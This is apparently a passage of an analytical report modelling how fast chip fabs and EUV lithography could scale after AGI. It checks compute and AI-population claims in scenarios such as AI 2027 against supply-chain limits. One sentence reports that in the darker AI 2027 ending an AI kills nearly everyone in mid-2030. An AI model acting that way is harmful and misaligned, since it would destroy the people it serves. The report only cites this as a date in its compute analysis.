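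Extra productivity helps less as lead times get longer. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same equation to distinguish two cases. When the lead time is short compared with the doubling time, growth is close to what it would be with no delay. When the lead time is at least as long as the doubling time, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of productivity, a, so each tenfold gain in productivity adds a similar amount to the growth rate.

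Binder's full model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers hundreds of industries and is less sensitive to delay than the simple equation. Delaying all structures by two years cuts the full model's growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49. The simple equation gives 0.37 because it delays machines as well as structures.

### Lead time and investment in chip fabs

If the lead time is two years, SEMI's forecast of 14% annual growth in advanced chip capacity implies that a is about 0.17. At that level of investment, shorter lead times would increase growth only a little. Cutting T to nine months would raise growth to 16%, and cutting it to zero would raise it to 19%. The Samsung engineer's estimate of 17–18% after AGI falls within this range.

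For capacity to double every year, a would have to be much higher:

**a = 0.69 × 2^T**

With a two-year lead time, a would have to be 2.8, about 16 times its present value, because the industry would be four times as large by the time the projects it started were finished. With a nine-month lead time, a would have to be about 1.2, or seven times its present value. The engineer and the people who expect an industrial explosion therefore disagree mainly about how far AGI could raise a.

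Part of the wait for an EUV machine is just a queue, which forms when ASML and its suppliers can't start enough machines. That part therefore belongs in *a* rather than *T*. Shortening the queue is largely a matter of building more machines at once.

Faster construction usually costs more, which lowers a because the same resources start fewer projects. The equation implies that an industry growing at rate r still benefits if the cost of a project rises by a factor of less than e^(r × years saved). With a = 1 and T = 2, saving a year is worth paying up to 53% more. Paying double for a leading-edge fab's building adds at most about 30% to the cost of the whole project, so it would be worthwhile if it saved more than about seven months.

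### The first years after AGI

The steady growth rate is a poor guide to the first few years. For the first T years after AGI arrives, the only projects that finish on schedule are ones the industry started before then. The table shows an industry with a two-year lead time that was growing 14% a year before AGI. Its capacity is 100 when AGI arrives, and the value of a immediately rises to 1 or 10.

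| Years after AGI | Capacity if a stays at 0.17 | Capacity if a rises to 1 | Capacity if a rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 114 | 114 |
| 2 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | 148 | 237 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 169 | 359 | 2,400 |
| 6 | 219 | 837 | 27,000 |

Even a huge increase in a makes no difference for two years. A forecast that applied the steady rate for a = 1 from the first day would put capacity at 235 after two years, when it would actually be 130. From then on, capacity stays about a year behind that forecast.

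With a = 1, growth jumps to 82% in the third year, when the first projects started after AGI are finished. It drops to 51% in the fourth year, because the projects finished that year were started while capacity was still growing slowly. The swings then get smaller, and growth settles at 53%. *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (Bambi, 2008) proved that a closely related model also reaches its steady path through such oscillations.

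The start-up delay can be much longer than T if one kind of factory has to come before another. In the transition model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electricity output first doubles after 2.4 years if new capital works immediately. A half-year lag on all new capital raises that to 4.1 years, and a one-year lag to 5.6. Each year of lag therefore delays the first doubling by more than three years, probably because the economy has to build more machine and metal plants before it can build many power stations. Converting existing factories saves at most a few months, since most make things people still need.

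Lithography has a similar chain, from polishing equipment to mirrors to finished machines. If each of these three steps took six months, the first additional machine would be ready after 18 months, and it would still have to be installed.

Outside investment could start more projects at once, but it affects when growth takes off more than the eventual growth rate. In Binder's simplest model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output has doubled after about five years if they invest 13% of GDP, and after about 12 years if they invest 0.1%. The long-run growth rate is the same in both cases.

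### When one input grows more slowly

A fab needs many inputs in roughly fixed proportions, so the scarcest one limits output. Suppose an industry starts with ten fabs that have 30 EUV machines each, and robots double the number of finished fab buildings every year. Suppose also that the number of EUV machines grows 25% a year, about the rate that ASML's current plans imply.

| Year | Fab buildings | EUV machines | Fabs the machines can equip |
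|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 300 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 375 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 469 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 586 | 19.5 |

Chip output grows 25% a year, and by the third year about 60 buildings have no EUV machines. Real companies would notice the shortage and stop building empty fabs. They could move some of the robots and money to ASML's suppliers, and growth would then depend on the values of a and T for making EUV machines.

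Several things could relieve the shortage. Fabs could first use any machines in storage, and companies could make some chips with DUV machines. If engineers redesigned the process to use 16 EUV passes per wafer instead of 20, the same machines could process 25% more wafers. In the example, that would provide a year's growth at once, but output would then resume growing 25% a year.

In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought that leading-edge chip production might hold back the whole economy, if not in the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of physical capital and that an economy can compensate for longer lead times by making the chip sector larger. The reader doubted that extra spending could expand such a complex industry fast enough. Another comment suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to scale up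 quickly but that production of chips on older processes would be much easier to expand.

Binder's answer is convincing for an economy that has already built a large chip-equipment industry, but less so for the first few years, when the existing equipment makers would have to expand many times over.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that each sector's payback time sets an upper limit on how fast the whole economy can grow. Payback time is how long a sector's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself and all the inputs it uses. In the simple equation, it is 1/a, excluding any construction delay. A sector with a long payback time slows the others even if its factories are quick to build.

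### What the simple equation leaves out

The equation assumes that the industry uses all its output to expand. If it used only half, *a* would fall from 1 to 0.5, and with a two-year lead time capacity would double every 2.4 years instead of 1.6. Chip companies would sell much of their output for running AI workers, so they would need supplies from the rest of the economy to keep *a* from falling.

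Every project in the equation also takes exactly T years and then works at full capacity. A real fab ramps up over months, and some projects finish late. Fabbri and colleagues describe other versions in which new capital becomes productive gradually. Spreading the output over time would smooth the sudden jump in the third year.

If an industry is short of money or materials, T should be closer to half the construction time, because builders spend money gradually. The first output still comes only after the whole project is finished.

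The equation's largest omission is learning. It holds a and T constant, which produces steady exponential growth. People who expect an industrial explosion think both would improve as the industry grew.

### How shorter lead times could accelerate growth

Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost of robots doubles the growth rate. In the delay equation, halving the cost doubles a, which raises the growth rate by only 41% if a starts at 1 and T = 2. The growth rate doubles only if the lead time also halves.

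The next table gives the steady doubling time in years at each stage, starting from those values and assuming an improvement after every three doublings of capacity.

| Capacity compared with the start | Only a doubles each time | Only T halves each time | Both improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 8 times | 1.15 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| 64 times | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 512 times | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

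Shortening lead times alone speeds up growth, but the doubling time can't fall below 0.69 years while a stays at 1. Raising productivity alone has no such limit, though each doubling of a brings a smaller proportional gain in the growth rate. The rapid acceleration that Davidson and Hadshar describe requires both lead times and productivity to keep improving.

A falling lead time also gives a temporary boost if it applies to projects already under way. If the lead time fell steadily from two years to one over two years, builders would finish three years' worth of projects in that time. This is the main way AGI could increase capacity before any of its own projects were complete, but it would work only where the remaining delay came from labour or planning.

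Lead times could also get longer as projects become larger. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to lead times. If the same were true of the whole industry, with a = 1 the doubling time would rise from 1.6 years to 2.0 after a tenfold expansion and 2.3 after a hundredfold one. Epoch AI's estimate includes the delay in moving from rented chips to new data centres and then new fabs, so it probably overstates how much longer each fab would take in an industry already building many.

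One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposed shrinking the factories and everything in them, since many machines work faster at smaller scales. The reader estimated that an economy built at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, although ovens and electric motors don't scale as well. Smaller machines would improve both a and T. But EUV mirrors would be hard to shrink without reducing the area they print or the detail they can resolve, so lithography would probably benefit less than ordinary machining.

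Some steps, such as cleaning, testing and wafer processing, may also have a minimum time. If T can't fall below six months, raising a from 1 to 8 would still cut the doubling time from about a year to three and a half months. Without that minimum, the industry could double in about a month at a = 8. These minimum times would therefore matter most once growth was already very fast. In the first years after AGI, the industry would gain more from starting many more fabs and EUV machines at once than from shortening these steps.

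## Testing scenario claims about compute and digital populations

Many scenarios set around the arrival of AGI predict how much compute will exist, or how many AI minds will be running, by a given date. A claim like this is consistent with the supply chain if existing and planned fabs and lithography machines could produce enough chips by then. Some claims pass this test only with an extra assumption, and others fail it.

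### AI 2027 up to the end of 2027

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and surpasses people at every cognitive task in December. The chip numbers come from a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, in which co-author Dean (2025) expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. More efficient chips would multiply compute by 1.35 a year, and higher chip output would multiply it by 1.65.

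So far the forecast has been a little low. The 2025 figure in the last column is Epoch AI's estimate of chips sold, and the later figures are projections based on sales continuing to grow 2.5-fold a year.

| End of year | Dean's forecast (H100-equivalents) | Estimate or recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 137 million |

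The forecast is that the industry will make 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027. At 35 to 50 per wafer, that takes 1.2 to 1.7 million leading-edge wafers, and AI companies are probably already using 1 to 1.5 million in 2026. Dean also expected AI data centres to draw about 33 gigawatts more at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. At 3.4 EUV machines per gigawatt, making the chips for that extra capacity would occupy about 110 machines for a year, a third of the number in use at the end of 2026. The industry therefore needs no new fab to meet the forecast. Memory is the main risk to the forecast, and Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit growth until 2027.

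In the scenario, OpenBrain's compute grows faster than the world's, to between 15 and 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Reaching 20 million by the end of 2027 would take growth of 3.4 times a year, which is slower than OpenAI's estimated growth in either 2024 or 2025.

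The explosive growth in the scenario comes entirely from software. In June 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast as they otherwise would, but overall progress is only about five times as fast because chips still arrive at the normal rate. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, another co-author, distinguishes a shortage of compute, which could slow AI research, from factory build times, which could slow the automation of the economy. *AI 2027* disputes the first bottleneck on the grounds that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently.

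The number of AI copies grows surprisingly little. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its best model in March 2027 and 400,000 in November, while its total compute also roughly doubles. Better software mostly makes the copies smarter and faster instead of more numerous. (Dean's figures for late 2027 are higher and don't quite agree with each other, with a million copies in the summary and 600,000 in the table.)

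The scenario's compute claims are consistent with the supply chain up to the end of 2027. We can't judge from chip lead times whether software could improve as fast as it does in the scenario.

### The robot economy of 2028 to 2030

From 2028, the AI 2027 scenario depends on factories. Superintelligent AI directs workers in special economic zones to convert existing factories and build new ones. By the end of 2028, these factories make a million robots a month. The robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster by trading with the human economy. AI 2027 cites Forethought's analysis and largely agrees with it, so this figure isn't independent support for Forethought's estimate of industrial growth.

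Fewer than 100,000 humanoids had ever been made by 2025, so twelve million robots a year would be a large increase, but the car industry already builds about 90 million much heavier vehicles a year. If each robot carried one processor the size of an H100's, the robots would use about 430,000 wafers a year, or 11% of the leading-edge output of 2025. Chip supply could therefore support the claim, but the claim also requires car plants and their suppliers to switch to making precise robot joints and motors within a year.

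New fabs would come too late to matter for most of the scenario. If workers in the zones started building fabs in mid-2028 and finished in the 13 to 16 months that Taiwanese crews might need with AI scheduling, the fabs would be ready between August and November 2029, and their first chips would be running between February and October 2030. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Until then, it would run almost entirely on chips from fabs planned before superintelligence arrived.

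Those fabs would still supply a lot of compute. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip output from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25 times after 2027. If chip efficiency kept rising 1.35 times a year, annual compute production would grow 1.7 times a year, about as fast as ASML's plans allow. The world would have around 500 million H100-equivalents by mid-2030.

The robot economy's size in early 2030 is much harder to explain. By then it has filled the economic zones and "large parts of the ocean". If its factories covered 1,000 square kilometres at the end of 2028, which is a guess, they would have to double 15 more times in about 14 months to cover a tenth of the world's oceans. Each doubling would take less than a month, which is inconsistent with a doubling time of about a year. Growth that fast would be possible only if robots soon reproduced as fast as insects, which the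 scenario describes as an eventual possibility.

### An AI population that grows 25-fold a year

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that, on current trends, the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year, because each year the supply of chips for running AI grows 2.5-fold and better software lets each chip run ten times as many copies of a model with a given level of ability.

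The software figure is probably too high because it is based on prices. The price of matching GPT-3.5, OpenAI's main model in late 2022, fell by a factor of 500 in under three years, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware, and some may have come from thinner profit margins. Removing hardware gains, which Epoch AI estimates at 49% a year, leaves a software gain of about 6.7 times a year and a population that grows about 17 times a year.

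MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that the compute for running AI could keep growing 2.5-fold a year for a decade, or 10,000-fold in all. If the world's whole stock of compute grew at that rate from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025, it would reach 100 billion in early 2035, with 60 billion of them made in the final year. Even if compute per wafer rose 25% a year throughout, making those 60 billion would take around 200 million leading-edge wafers, more than 50 times the output of 2025.

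Making those wafers and the memory to go with them would take about 8,000 EUV machines, each 50% faster than today's. There would be about 1,200 by then if ASML kept making 110 a year after 2028. Machine supply can therefore support this growth rate for the next couple of years, while AI companies can still take wafers from phones and PCs. The growth could continue for a decade only if lithography expands far beyond ASML's plans or chips improve much faster. Compute per wafer would have to rise about 50% a year for roughly 1,500 machines to be enough.

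The paper's main conclusion requires much less growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort, and they raise this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, algorithms improve by a factor of 2.5 each year after AI matches human researchers, or nearly 10,000 times over a decade, with no new chips. Increasing the number of chips by a factor of 1.5 each year would multiply that by 58. The conclusion could therefore hold even if fabs are built slowly, provided software keeps improving at that rate for ten years.

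### Scenarios with more time

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* is one of the few scenarios to give an explicit pace for lithography. China starts 15 years behind ASML and advances twice as fast as ASML did, so it would take seven and a half years to reach where ASML was at the start. In the scenario, China has immersion DUV machines fit for mass production between 2028 and 2030. This is consistent with events so far, since China began limited commercial production of such machines in 2026. At twice ASML's speed, China's EUV prototype of early 2025 would lead to mass production around 2031. That would be fast, because the sources who described the prototype to Reuters didn't expect it to produce working chips until 2030.

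*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a course of action for governments and is not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Over such a long period, lead times matter much less than decisions about how many chips to make. Even if the stock of AI compute grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year from the end of 2025, it would reach nearly six billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2039.

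### How many minds the existing chips could run

If each mind needs one H100-equivalent, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 could run 20 million minds. A billion minds would need 50 times as many chips, and a trillion would need 50,000 times as many.

| Minds | Years at 3.3 times a year | Years at 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| 1 trillion | 9.1 | 26.7 |

The recent trend implies a stock of 53 million chips at the end of 2026. Reaching a billion from there would take 2.5 years in the faster case and 7.2 years in the slower one. The slower case is a little too pessimistic because it assumes the stock grows by a factor of only 1.5 each year. If growth in annual sales fell to that rate immediately, the stock would still grow faster for a while, because 2026 sales are so large compared with all earlier sales, and it would pass a billion in just under six years.

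Electricity would be a problem too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 764,000 H100-equivalents and 618 megawatts in October 2026, or about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a billion would draw 800 gigawatts and a trillion would draw 800 terawatts. The latter is over 40 times the rate at which humanity now uses energy, although chips should become more efficient long before anyone could make a trillion.

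One chip per mind is a reasonable central guess, but the range of estimates is very wide. In a 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. An H100 can do about that many 16-bit operations a second. Carlsmith's main range runs from 10^13 to 10^17, and he gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21. At 10^21, all the chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 20 minds.

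The performance of real models suggests that the compute needed is towards the low end of the range. In early 2025, DeepSeek published operating data for one day, when it used an average of about 1,800 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections, to write 168 billion tokens. That is about 1,070 tokens a second per chip. AI 2027 puts human thinking speed at ten words a second, or around 13 tokens, so each chip's output matched about 80 streams of thought at human speed. However, DeepSeek's model was far from AGI, and a more capable one might need much more compute per token.

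Dean assumes a larger model. In the late-2027 forecast, a million H100-equivalents run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each, or about 19 human-speed minds per chip. Dean also guesses that the human brain is comparable to a model with about a trillion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, running that model at human speed would take about 3 × 10^13 operations a second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

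The table shows how much the answer depends on this number. All the minds run at human speed, and the last two columns give the years needed to reach a billion minds, starting from 20 million chips.

| Estimate of compute per mind | Minds per H100-equivalent | Minds on 20 million | Years at 3.3 times | Years at 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, high (10^17) | 0.01 | 200,000 | 7.1 | 21 |
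| Carlsmith, central (10^15) | 1 | 20 million | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| Karnofsky (10^14) | 10 | 200 million | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Dean, late 2027 | 19 | 390 million | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek's 2025 data | 80 | 1.6 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Carlsmith, low (10^13) | 100 | 2 billion | 0 | 0 |

The Karnofsky row comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), in which Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that the chips used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The figure assumes that training takes about 10^30 operations and that each copy needs 10^14 a second:

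**10^30 ÷ (10^14 per second × 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 300 million copies**

Running the copies in Karnofsky's claim doesn't require a new fab, because the developer must already have the chips to train the model. The number of copies is smaller if training takes less compute. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain uses a total of about 4 × 10^28 operations to train its AI up to September 2027. The same amount of compute would be enough to run 13 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's claim therefore holds only if AGI takes a very large amount of compute to train and little to run. A company could run more copies than these figures imply if it also used chips that it hadn't needed for training.

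### Speed and memory

The amount of thinking a scenario's digital population does also depends on how fast each mind runs. In September 2027, OpenBrain's 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people, so they do about as much thinking as 15 million copies at human speed.

Running copies faster reduces their total output more than that conversion suggests. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, but hundreds of copies running at once can share each read. Faster copies have to run in smaller groups spread over more chips, so fewer copies share each read. In Dean's example, hardware equivalent to 100,000 H100s can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies are 30 times as fast, but together they generate only about a fifteenth as many tokens.

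Each copy also needs its own memory for the text it is working on. Dean's example allows 25 gigabytes per copy. An H100 has around 90 gigabytes, enough for three or four copies if no memory is set aside for the model itself. At that rate, 20 million H100s could keep about 70 million copies active, however efficient the arithmetic became. Better software could reduce the memory each copy needs, and idle copies could move to slower storage, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could still limit the population before a shortage of processors did.

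### Why some populations need new fabs and others don't

The number of chips a population needs is roughly:

**chips = minds × chips per mind at human speed × running speed ÷ software gain**

Fab and tool lead times limit only growth in the number of chips. If software doubles the number of minds each chip can run, the population can double within weeks on hardware that is already installed. The next table starts with 20 million minds, each running on one chip, and combines slow chip growth with two rates of software improvement.

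| Minds | Chips 1.5 times a year, no software gain | With software 3 times a year | With software 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 trillion | 26.7 years | 7.2 years | 4.0 years |

If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, developers could run a billion minds after 1.7 years without adding chips. Efficiency would have to keep improving, and developers would have to use the gains to run more minds. OpenBrain instead uses most of the gains to make its copies smarter and faster.

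Some minds may need an amount of compute that better software can't reduce much. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy run by ems, which are computer emulations of particular human brains. Hanson assumes that people can copy a brain's structure without understanding it well enough to redesign it. Simplifying an em too far could turn it into a different mind or stop it from working. Carlsmith's estimate may be too low for ems, because it covers the compute needed to match the brain's abilities, not to reproduce its cells. Once programmers found the most efficient faithful emulation, doubling the number of ems would take twice as much hardware.

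Hanson expects the em economy to double about every month. If the em population grew at that rate, it would rise from 20 million to a trillion in 16 months. With today's methods, even a rushed 3 nm wafer takes about five weeks to process and another eight to become a finished chip. The economy would grow eightfold in those 13 weeks. If a fab took nine months to build, the economy would grow 512-fold during construction.

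Monthly doubling is therefore inconsistent with present chip manufacturing, however many robots work on it. It would require factories and the machines inside them to be made in days or weeks. Hanson was writing about a period perhaps a century away, so he can reasonably assume that. Anyone who claims that ems will arrive in 2030 and double every month would have to explain how factories and their machines came to be made so quickly.

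### A checklist for any scenario

1. **What does the number count?** It could be chips, effective compute, copies of a model or human-speed minds.
2. **How fast is the growth?** Divide the final number by the starting number and convert the result to a yearly factor. The world's AI compute has recently grown about threefold a year.
3. **How much of it is software?** Divide that out first. Only the remainder needs more chips.
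4. **When must the wafers start?** Count back six to eleven months from the date when the chips have to be running.
5. **How many wafers does it take?** Divide the new H100-equivalents by 35, or by 50 for better designs, and compare the result with the 3.8 million leading-edge wafers made in 2025.
6. **Are there enough EUV machines?** Allow about 3.4 working for a year per gigawatt of new AI chips. ASML plans to ship about 85 in 2027.
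7. **Does it need new fabs?** If so, look for a date when construction starts, and add the time to build the fab and raise its yield.
8. **What does one mind cost to run?** Check the compute, memory and speed assumed for each. A tenfold change in compute per mind changes the population tenfold.
9. **Is there enough power?** Allow about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or less for later chips.
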